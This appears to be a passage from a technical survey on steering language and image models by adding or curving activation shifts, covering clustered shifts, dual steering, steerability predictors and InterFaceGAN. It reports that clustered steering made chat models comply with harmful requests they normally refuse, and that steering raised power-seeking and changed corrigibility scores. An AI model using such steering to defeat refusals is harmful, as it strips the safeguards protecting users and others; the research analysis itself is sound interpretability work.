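Abdullaev and colleagues allow for several clusters without estimating covariances. They use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split each class into K clusters, with centres a₁, …, a_K for the class without the concept and b₁, …, b_K for the class with it. Optimal transport between the two sets of centres gives weights Pᵢⱼ, which say how much of cluster i should move to cluster j. The method then replaces h with

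h + α Σ wᵢⱼ(h)(bⱼ − aᵢ), summed over all i and j,

where wᵢⱼ(h) is proportional to Pᵢⱼ·exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖²/2σ²), the weights add up to 1, and σ sets how quickly a cluster's influence fades with distance. An activation therefore follows mainly the shifts of nearby clusters. With K = 1, this is the ordinary difference of means.

The main test measured how often each method made seven chat models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Clustered shifts had a higher success rate than the constant shift in every model, by 1 to 7 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 91.3% to 98.1%. Average scores on general benchmarks stayed within one point of those for the constant shift.

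The gains are small, between one and seven extra successes per model on 104 test requests. The clustered method also had more chances to do well, because for at least two Qwen models the reported rate is the highest in a sweep over K. The success rate showed no steady trend as K increased.

Matching the clusters badly is worse than ignoring them and applying a constant shift. In Qwen2.5 7B with five clusters, the constant shift had a success rate of 91.3%. Matching clusters by optimal transport raised this to 95.2%, but sending each cluster to its nearest counterpart lowered it to 76.9%, and spreading each cluster's movement evenly over all targets lowered it to 42.3%.

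Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own variances, which would correct for differences in spread within matched clusters. This did not improve results, possibly because each cluster had too few examples to estimate the variances accurately.

The toxicity experiments compared clustered shifts with Linear-AcT, an earlier technique that learns an affine map. In Llama 3 8B, toxic outputs fell from 4.8% without steering to 1.9% with Linear-AcT and 1.2% with clustered shifts. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 9.17 to 9.32 with Linear-AcT and 9.85 with clustered shifts, and the order was the same in the other two models. The clustered method therefore reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT but did slightly more damage to ordinary text. This comparison does not include a constant shift.

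### Reading with one vector and writing with another

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, look for the best affine map for a different task, which is to replace one concept with another while disturbing everything else as little as possible. For a single pair of concepts, such as "horse" and "motorcycle", their solution simplifies to

h + r(h)(c₂ − c₁), where r(h) = c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁).

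Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all activations. The vector c₁ is the covariance between the activation and a label that is 1 for horses and 0 otherwise, so it points from the overall mean towards the mean activation for horses. Similarly, c₂ is the same covariance for motorcycles.

The formula uses the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹c₁ to read "horse" and adds the change along a different direction, c₂ − c₁. If horses and motorcycles are equally common in the data, the average horse activation moves by exactly the difference between the two means, as it would with a constant shift. An activation with a "horse" reading of zero does not move.

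In the image generator SDXL, this map and two alternatives turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. But when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, the two alternatives turned it into a horse. A standard score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" fell to about 53 with those methods, while it stayed at 70.7 with *MidSteer*.

That failure is weak evidence about constant shifts, because the method that Gaintseva and colleagues call vanilla steering is a reflection, h − 2(h·s)s, which reverses the sign of h's component along s. A constant shift from "horse" to "motorcycle" would move the representation of a motorcycle further in the motorcycle direction, which might cause distortion but would not turn the motorcycle into a horse.

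The same caution applies to their test on Llama 2 7B Chat, where they tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness. At strength 5, *MidSteer* reduced the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and preserved unrelated concepts, which scored 8.46 before steering and 8.48 after. The corresponding reflection-type method left toxicity at 0.380 and reduced the score for unrelated concepts to 3.11. The helpfulness score did not rise under *MidSteer*. The researchers used 50,000 samples to estimate Σ, far more than a difference of means needs.

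### Thirty-six behaviours

It would be useful to predict when a constant shift will work, because the more flexible methods need extra data and tuning. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for such a predictor in 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later.

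For each dataset, they gave Llama 2 7B Chat the same question twice, once followed by the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other answer. They subtracted the two activations at layer 13 and averaged the differences over 250 questions to get a steering vector. They tested this vector on 500 new questions, measuring how much adding it shifted the model's preference towards the answer that shows the behaviour.

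The average effect was positive, but about a third of the questions moved in the wrong direction. This proportion ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two properties of the training activations predicted both the size of the effect and the share of questions that moved the wrong way. One was agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The other was the distance between the two classes along the steering vector, in standard deviations.

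Even the most steerable datasets were far from a uniform shift. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in these datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. These cosines correspond to typical angles of about 60° and more than 75°. For comparison, 250 unrelated differences would have an average cosine of 1/√250 ≈ 0.06 with their own mean.

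The thesis also found that the lengths of the differences had a single peak in every dataset, with a similar relative spread, and concluded that inconsistent direction causes more trouble than inconsistent length. But a single peak in the lengths does not rule out clusters. In the example with two topics, the concept moved one topic by (3, 0) and the other by (0, 3), so all the differences have length 3 even though their directions form two clusters.

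In the less steerable datasets, the classes overlapped along the difference of means but separated completely along the linear discriminant and almost completely along a logistic-regression probe. This result has little bearing on steering. Braun fitted and evaluated these directions on the same 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier can separate that many points under almost any labelling, so the clean separation may be overfitting.

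### Agreement and vector length

Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the length of the steering vector. Braun and colleagues added the difference of means without normalizing its length. When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their average is shorter. If two datasets have differences of equal length but agreements of 0.5 and 0.25, the first steering vector is twice as long as the second and shifts the model's activations twice as far. The effect would then be larger in the first dataset even if both directions were equally good.

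The share of questions that move the wrong way is a better test because, for a small push, doubling the length doubles the effect on each question without changing its sign. Agreement predicted this share too, so length alone cannot explain the relationship.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the comparison to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. It measures steerability as the change in the model's preference per unit of steering strength. The best predictor it found was the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖δ‖²/(T₊ + T₋), where T₊ and T₋ are the total variances of the two classes. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 over all models, datasets and layers, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability.

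| Measure | Correlation within each model | After controlling for dataset | After controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the steering vector | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity is high when the classes remain separable after projection onto a few random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the individual differences fill. The two simplest measures were the best predictors.

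A high signal-to-noise ratio means that the classes are far apart relative to their total spread. The ratio can be low even when the best probe is accurate. In the example with covariance diag(100, 1) and δ = (2, 2), it is 8/202 ≈ 0.04, although the discriminant separates the classes by two standard deviations. When the two variances are equal, the ratio is half the square of ‖δ‖/√T, the quantity that determines how well a random direction separates the classes. Steering therefore seems to work best for concepts whose classes even a random direction can partly separate. The length of δ may also contribute to the correlation between the ratio and steering success, since the ratio contains ‖δ‖².

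To explain the correlation, the study built artificial activations with a known concept direction. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91). It was much more weakly correlated with the number of other active features (−0.33) and uncorrelated with the largest overlap between features (−0.01). The earlier formula for the sampling error of a difference of means predicts the close link between signal-to-noise ratio and recovery.

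Sampling error is unlikely to explain the failures Braun reports, though. For most of the 36 datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. The researchers estimated the average difference accurately, but in some datasets it represented individual questions poorly.

### The cost of finding a layer and a strength

Braun and colleagues used one layer and mostly one strength for all 36 behaviours, so some failures could come from using the wrong layer or strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that this problem is common. They think a useful single vector often exists, but finding the layer and strength at which it works can take extensive searching.

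The study tested 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, it built 500 differences by combining five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions. An automated search then tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength, and a language model scored the steered text. The study counted how many trials each concept needed to reach 95% of the best score found.

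Robertson and colleagues used agreement between differences to narrow the search for a layer. They computed the average cosine between pairs of differences at the last prompt token, before the model starts its answer, and searched only the 15 layers where this was highest. The average number of trials fell from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best score changed by only 0.16 points out of 100. Some of the reduction in trials must come from having fewer layers to search. Comparing the method with a search over 15 layers from the middle of the network would show how much the agreement scores add.

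The restriction noticeably reduced the best score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. In most of these 8 cases, agreement at the last prompt token followed a different pattern across layers from agreement during the answer. Researchers can check for this mismatch before the search.

A better search did not make all concepts equally steerable. Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as the average cosine between differences for the same question, divided by the average cosine over all pairs of differences. If the average cosine is 0.8 within a question but 0.4 overall, the granularity is 2. A high value means that different prompts give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. Clusters with different shifts would produce this pattern, but curved classes could too.

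Concepts with higher granularity, whose direction changed more between questions, tended to have a slower search (a correlation of 0.44) and a lower best score (−0.46). Each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. The second still suggests that poor settings do not fully explain the low scores, because these concepts scored lower even after the search.

The three studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Braun and colleagues compared behaviours at a fixed layer, while Robertson and colleagues used agreement to choose among layers for a given concept. *Signatures of Steerability* found that separation and steerability remained related after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. A fixed setting can therefore make a steerable concept look unsteerable, but concepts also differ in how well one vector works for them.

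### Does agreement cause reliable steering?

The evidence for all these predictors is correlational. Braun's thesis suggests that agreement, class separation and reliable steering may all result from the model representing the behaviour along one consistent direction. If so, raising the agreement without making the representation more consistent would not necessarily improve steering.

Braun and colleagues came close to testing this when they built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which included instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. For two types that included instructions and left out the final answer, vectors built from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from all the pairs on most datasets. Yet no prompt type steered clearly better than the others, and for every type, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between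 29% and 43% of questions.

An instruction can raise agreement without capturing anything about the behaviour, because the same two instructions precede every question in a dataset and their wording adds nearly the same vector to every difference. The tests also used a prompt format closer to that of the original vectors, which may have put the instruction-based vectors at a disadvantage. The result still shows that agreement is a poor target to optimise, and that comparing agreement between vectors built in different ways can be misleading.

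Changing the steering method gives more direct evidence about shape. If clusters with different shifts cause some of the failures, a method that adapts to the clusters should do better than a constant shift. Abdullaev and colleagues' results suggest that it does, but the gains were modest and the constant shift already succeeded on 74% to 95% of the requests. Robertson and colleagues tried simpler remedies that still produce a single vector, such as giving every difference the same length before averaging. These helped mainly with low-granularity concepts, as we would expect if a constant shift cannot match a direction that changes between questions.

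A stronger test would apply constant and clustered shifts to many concepts. It would tune the layer and strength equally for both and set the same limit on damage to unrelated text. If differences in shape cause the failures, the advantage of clustered shifts should grow with granularity.

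## Curved representations and straight steering paths

When activations form clusters, the correct steering shift changes abruptly from one cluster to the next. It can also change gradually if the activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. Researchers call such a surface an activation manifold, and their standard example is the circle formed by the days of the week.

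### A straight line through the week

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, and Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the furthest, Saturday. If the model only produces activations near the seven days, no input produces this midpoint. The problem is much smaller between neighbouring days, where the midpoint is only 0.10 inside the circle.

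A circle also has no single vector for "one day later". Each one-day step, such as Monday to Tuesday, has a length of 0.87 but points in a different direction. The seven steps lead back to the start, so they add up to zero. A difference of means computed over all seven would therefore be zero, even though each day differs from the next.

### Several dimensions, or no linear description

The circle still has a simple linear description, but it needs two dimensions instead of one. The dot product with the unit vector towards Wednesday is 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a linear probe can identify each day. Adding a fixed vector turns Monday into Thursday, and a single rotation, which is a linear map, moves every day forward by one.

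In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it does not split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both nonzero. Using sparse autoencoders, they found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months.

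Other concepts can't be described linearly, however many of the original coordinates are used. Suppose the examples with a concept lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without it at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are at the origin, so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the classes. A classifier needs the product of the two coordinates. Finding a circle in a model is evidence of a multi-dimensional feature, but not of this more serious failure of linearity.

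### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether steering works better when it follows the curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with similar questions about months, letters and ages, and fitted two curves for each concept:

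- For the activation curve, they took the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32 and kept its 64 leading principal components. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the averages.
- For the behaviour curve, they averaged the model's output probabilities for each correct answer and took square roots. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere. They fitted another spline on that sphere and squared its coordinates to recover probabilities.

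Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other concepts. Straight-line distances between activations agreed less well with distances along the behaviour curve, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays but only 0.36 for ages.

They then steered between pairs of averages, such as those for Tuesday and Friday, through 50 points on either the curve or the straight line. At each point, they inserted the activation into 16 prompts and recorded the output. Steering along the curve moved probability through the intermediate days in order. Steering along the straight line tended to move it directly from the starting day to the destination, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day near the middle.

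A path's score measures how far its output distributions are from the behaviour curve. At each of 50 points on the path, the output distribution p is compared with the nearest distribution q on the curve. Their overlap, Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), is 1 when p and q are identical. The score is the sum of −log(overlap) over the 50 points, so dividing it by 50 and reversing the logarithm gives a typical overlap (the geometric mean).

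| Concept | Score, straight path | Score, curved path | Typical overlap, straight | Typical overlap, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The curved path improved the score by a factor of about 2.8 on average. But for weekdays and months, even the straight path mostly produced outputs close to natural ones, presumably because the jump takes up only a few of the 50 points. The difference is larger for letters and ages.

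The straight and curved methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The straight method replaced all 4,096 numbers with a blend of two averages, whereas the curved method changed only the 64 leading components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. The straight method therefore also erased information about the prompt, which may explain some of its poor score. Testing a straight path within the same 64 components would separate the effect of this lost information from the effect of the path's shape.

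Another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues avoids this problem. They chose a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line and changing only 32 components. The solutions bent towards the activation curve, with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. Some bending was likely because the outputs had to pass through Wednesday on the way from Tuesday to Friday, and activations near the Wednesday average are an obvious way to produce "Wednesday".

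They also trained a small video model of a car in a valley, where the car's position really is continuous. Midway along a straight path, the decoded image showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill. The near-perfect correlation between the two curves (0.996) is weaker evidence here, because the "behaviour" was itself calculated from the activation's distances to the average activation for each position.

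### Are the arcs any more natural than the chords?

A spline passes through the averages, but real activations may not lie on the curve between them. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which steers along curves learned by an autoencoder, does not claim that a smooth activation manifold exists, because its data cover only a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the arcs of the fitted weekday circle by steering Llama 3.1 8B around it in equal steps. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, the output changed smoothly. At layer 2, it barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. The smooth transitions therefore depend partly on steering close to the output, where little computation remains.

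Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the arcs between days. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation towards that of a neighbouring day, which suggested that the arcs might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and that irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by 1.1 to 1.8 hours.

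Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days did not produce activations along the arcs either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely, but stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days. An even split reduced their distance from the centre by 21–27%.

Gupta and colleagues got the most useful result for additive steering from ordinary text, using 49,678 web excerpts that each ended in a weekday. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, so many fell inside the circle. The researchers then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius, and seven distinct clusters appeared.

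Context moves the whole circle of weekday representations but mostly preserves its orientation. The vector from Monday to Thursday is therefore similar across contexts, so adding it can change a Monday representation into a Thursday one even though the days lie on a circle. The straight line between the two days crosses a region where activations don't normally occur, but additive steering at full strength adds the whole vector at once, so the activation doesn't stop in that region.

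Weekdays are discrete, so concepts with continuous values may behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity is an imperfect sign that an activation is natural, and that the weekday tokens in the output vocabulary account for part of the sevenfold pattern.

### A controlled test of curvature

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) steered behaviours and personality traits along curved paths. Their method uses polynomial kernel PCA, which finds principal components among products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. It adds the difference between class means in this new space, then uses an approximate inverse to convert the result back into an activation. The part of the original activation that the components do not capture stays the same. A straight step in the new space becomes a curved one in activation space, whose length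 and direction depend on the starting point.

A controlled test used two classes on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ, embedded in 512 dimensions. The curvature κ ranged from 0.1 to 20, and the steering strength from 0 to 20. Straight and curved steering performed similarly below κ = 2, but beyond about κ = 8, straight steering pushed points far from the data. Above κ = 10, curved steering stayed about three times closer to the data than straight steering did. Across all settings, curved steering came at least as close to the centre of the target class in 72.9% of cases.

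The dimension was always 512, so high dimensionality alone did not make straight steering fail. But the sphere's radius fell from 100 to 0.5 while the range of steering strengths stayed the same. Relative to the radius, a given strength was therefore 200 times as large at the highest curvature as at the lowest, and a smaller strength would have avoided some of the damage.

The results on language models were mixed. The table gives the largest percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the target behaviour, and the increase in a trait score out of 100 assigned by another language model.

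| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
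| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. The abstract's phrase "consistently outperforms" is therefore too strong. The advantage was clearest for the multiple-choice behaviours, where the curved method did better in seven of eight comparisons. Straight steering hardly affected these behaviours in Phi, yet it raised Phi's trait scores by 61 to 90 points. One possible explanation is that the multiple-choice tests used too small a push for Phi.

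Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature, but their evidence for curvature is weak. They trained autoencoders on the activations and divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance in the autoencoder's coordinates. The ratio often differed from 1, but a flat surface would also give a ratio of 2 if the autoencoder's coordinates were half the scale of the activations. Their closer analysis of corrigibility found clusters that needed different steering directions, so a separate shift for each cluster might give the same benefit.

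### Binary concepts and short steps

The findings on ordered concepts apply only partly to binary ones. Truthful and untruthful answers have no intermediate states between them, so a sudden jump from one to the other may be exactly what the user wants. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts that still need testing.

A changing direction is the more relevant problem for binary concepts. On the weekday circle, the direction of "one day later" turns 51° each day. If the direction from untruthful to truthful turned like this from one topic to another, a single vector would work for some topics and not others. The individual differences that Braun and colleagues measured point in widely varying directions, but noise and separate clusters could cause this without any curvature.

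For a gradual curve, we can calculate when a straight step is accurate enough. A step of length s along the tangent to a circle of radius R ends √(R² + s²) from the centre, so it misses the circle by about s²/(2R).

| Step length | Distance from the circle |
|---|---|
| 0.1R | 0.005R |
| 0.5R | 0.12R |
| R | 0.41R |

Halving a short step reduces the error to about a quarter, but only if the vector points along the curve at the activation's starting point. If the vector points 30° away from the curve, half of the step's length pushes the activation off the curve, however short the step is. Following a curve over a longer distance takes many short steps, with a new direction calculated for each.

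### Probe vectors in the dual space

The output layer is another source of curvature, even if the activations are not arranged in a curved shape. The same push may change an uncertain prediction substantially but hardly affect one that is nearly certain. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the distance between activations by how much the resulting predictions differ, in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*.

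With λ as the final activation and γ(y) as the output vector of token y, as before, the softmax function gives the token the probability

P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ(y) − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ(y)), summed over all tokens.

The same prediction also has dual coordinates, given by the gradient of A:

φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) = Σ P(y | λ)γ(y).

This dual map sends an activation to the average output vector, weighted by the predicted probabilities. A probe vector β belongs in the dual space because, like an output vector, it acts through dot products with activations. Adding β directly to λ therefore mixes two kinds of object, as in the earlier example of centimetres and metres. Park and colleagues compare two rules:

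- Ordinary addition: λₜ = λ₀ + tβ.
- Dual steering: φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

Their theorem concerns the best way to reach a chosen probe reading, β·λ = c. It measures the change in prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P₀ ‖ P) = Σ P₀(y) log(P₀(y)/P(y)), where P₀ is the original distribution and P the steered one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The probe gives the concept's probability exactly, as σ(β·λ + b) for every activation λ, where σ is the logistic function.
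- Some activation with β·λ = c has the smallest possible divergence from the original prediction.
- The concept can change independently of everything else. For word pairs such as "father" and "mother", the split between male and female must be the same for every pair, both at the start and at every activation with β·λ = c.

Under these assumptions, the activation with the smallest divergence satisfies the dual steering rule for some t. It also causes the smallest change in off-target probabilities, which are the probabilities after each pair is merged into one item.

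The proof starts from the gradient of the divergence with respect to λ, which is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, this gradient must be perpendicular to the plane β·λ = c, so it is a multiple of β. For the second part, let m₀ be the original total probability of all the word pairs. The divergence equals m₀ times the divergence of the concept's probabilities, plus the off-target divergence. The probe reading fixes the concept's probability, so the first term is constant on the plane, and minimising the total divergence minimises the off-target divergence.

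### "Father", "mother" and "friend"

Park and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "He is my". Changing the concept from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. We can simplify the example to only these three words, with output vectors (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". The probe for male to female is the "mother" vector minus the "father" vector, β = (2, 0).

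Suppose the starting probabilities are 60% for "father", 1% for "mother" and 39% for "friend", which corresponds to λ₀ = (−2.05, 1.62). Ordinary addition increases the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. When the first coordinate reaches 0, "father" and "mother" are equally likely.

| Stage | "Father" | "Mother" | "Friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| Halfway, ordinary addition | 14% | 14% | 72% |
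| Halfway, dual steering | 30.5% | 30.5% | 39% |
| End, either method | 1% | 60% | 39% |

The vector for "friend" is perpendicular to β, so ordinary addition of β doesn't change the word's score, which is the dot product of its vector with the activation. The probability of "friend" still nearly doubles, because the score for "father" falls before the score for "mother" has risen enough to replace it.

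Dual steering avoids this by adding tβ to the average output vector, which moves a probability of exactly t from "father" to "mother". The starting average is (−0.59, 0.39), and t = 0.295 moves it to (0, 0.39). In activation space, the path curves from (−2.05, 1.62) down to (0, 0.25) and back up to (2.05, 1.62). In this example, ordinary addition has this problem only if steering stops partway.

### Dual steering in Gemma and MetaCLIP

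φ cannot move indefinitely, because an average of output vectors must stay inside their convex hull. In the example, t cannot exceed 0.6, where the probability of "father" reaches zero. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps. At each step, they solve (C + εI)v = β, where C is the covariance of the output vectors under the current prediction and ε is a small constant, and move the activation along v. The path curves because C changes with the prediction. The causal inner product also uses a covariance of output vectors, but it uses the same one throughout, computed over the whole vocabulary.

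They tested this at the final layer of the language model Gemma-3-4B. They took the activations at the first 256 tokens of each of 10,000 web texts and compiled over 300 word pairs for changes such as "operate" to "operates" or English to French. They kept contexts in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 70%. They then steered until the target side had 99.99% of the total probability assigned to the pairs.

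Ordinary addition and dual steering both reached the target, but dual steering better preserved the total probability of the word pairs and the distribution and ranking of off-target tokens. After the text "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary addition temporarily made the unrelated word "to" much more likely, while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

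The same mathematics applies to MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, if images take the place of tokens. Park and colleagues used photographs and generated pictures of coloured shapes, with two images per description in the main experiments. When they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog by ordinary addition, the top result partway through was a picture of both a cat and a dog. Dual steering moved probability from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle, and again preserved off-target images better than ordinary addition did.

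Ordinary addition often worked well when the added vector was a difference of average activations. For several concepts, adding this vector kept the pairs' total probability steady and the off-target divergence low, although the rankings could still change. This fits the theory, because a difference of activations is a displacement in the space where steering adds it. The objection is therefore strongest against using a probe's weights as a steering vector.

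The theorem's assumption about the probe also fails in practice. Dual-steered activations usually had a lower concept probability than real contexts with the same probe reading, so the reading did not exactly determine the probability. Dual steering still disturbed other predictions less, but the theorem does not guarantee this when its assumptions fail.

### Carrying the output geometry back to middle layers

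Most steering takes place in the middle layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the calculation to them. Let J contain the first-order effects of a middle-layer activation on the final one. A small push δ then changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about

½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀCJ.

The smallest push, as measured by G, that produces a given change in the probe reading is proportional to G⁻¹Jᵀβ. This formula needs a correction when G has no inverse. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses the same rule with a regularising term.

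Wang and colleagues tested three binary concepts, the verb changes from "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". At equal concept probability, the difference of means caused more off-target divergence than their method, by a median factor of 1.42 in GPT-2 Small, and 2.22 and 1.77 in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The difference of means did better in about 30% of cases. To isolate the effect of G, they replaced it with the identity matrix, which increased off-target divergence by median factors of 1.30 to 2.45. G made no significant difference at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models.

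These results show that equally long pushes can have very different side effects, even for binary concepts. They do not yet show that curvature is responsible. Curvature requires G to vary between activations. If G were the same for every activation, one linear change of coordinates would turn it into the identity, and straight paths would be optimal. Steering with a single G averaged over many contexts would show how much of the improvement depends on that variation.

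### Curvature and high dimension

High dimensionality does not cause the problems in the weekday circle and the three-word example. Each example fits in a plane, and embedding it in 4,096 dimensions does not change the midpoint between Monday and Thursday or the probability of "friend".

High dimensionality alone causes a different problem when interpolating between two activations. Two independent standard Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions each have length about 64 and are nearly perpendicular, so their midpoint has length only about 45. A vector drawn from this distribution would almost never be that short, even though the distribution contains no curved concept. Adding the same vector to every activation avoids this problem because it shifts the whole distribution without averaging activations.

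Averaging activations shrinks them for a similar reason. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged activations over seven prompts for each weekday, and the average of seven independent variations is typically shorter than a single variation by a factor of √7 ≈ 2.6. Their straight method replaced complete activations with blends of these averages, so both high dimension and curvature may have contributed to its poor score.

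High dimension can also make curvature a bigger problem, because a curve in 64 dimensions can keep turning in new directions long after a curve in a plane has run out of them. Suppose the average activations for ages more than a few years apart are perpendicular vectors of length 1, measured from their common centre. The midpoint between ages 20 and 60 is then 0.71 from both endpoints but 1.22 from age 40. On the weekday circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is closer to the days in between than to Monday or Thursday. This difference could explain why straight-line distances correlated poorly with the behaviour curve for ages, and why straight steering jumped to the destination without passing through the values in between.

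## Linear edits in image generators

An image generator starts from a random vector whose distribution its developers choose, whereas the distribution of a language model's activations results from training, so researchers have to measure it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), this vector is called the latent code z, and the generator is trained to turn it into an image that a second network cannot tell from a photograph. The code usually comes from a standard Gaussian, so the formulas for random lengths and angles apply without any assumption about training, and we can calculate how unusual an edited code is.

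### Two edits at d = 512

Face generators often use codes with 512 dimensions. A typical code then has a length of √512 ≈ 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Consider two common edits:

- Averaging two random codes gives a midpoint with a length of about 16. This is more than nine standard deviations below the typical length.
- Adding 5 units along a concept direction n, to a code with no component along n, gives a length of √(512 + 25) ≈ 23.2. This is less than one standard deviation above the typical length.

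The edited code has an ordinary length, but its projection onto n is 5. Projections of random codes onto any fixed direction have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so fewer than one in a million is more than 5 from 0. The midpoint has an unusual length but an ordinary projection onto n, so a length check detects only the midpoint and a projection check detects only the edited code.

A useful edit can be much smaller than 5. If a face smiled exactly when n·z was positive, smiling faces would have an average projection of 0.8 and the others −0.8. Adding 1.6 would then raise the average of the non-smiling faces to that of the smiling ones.

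### InterFaceGAN

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced InterFaceGAN, a method for finding such directions. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, an early high-resolution face generator, and used another network to score each face for five attributes. For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier on the faces' latent codes and used the unit vector perpendicular to its boundary as the concept direction n.

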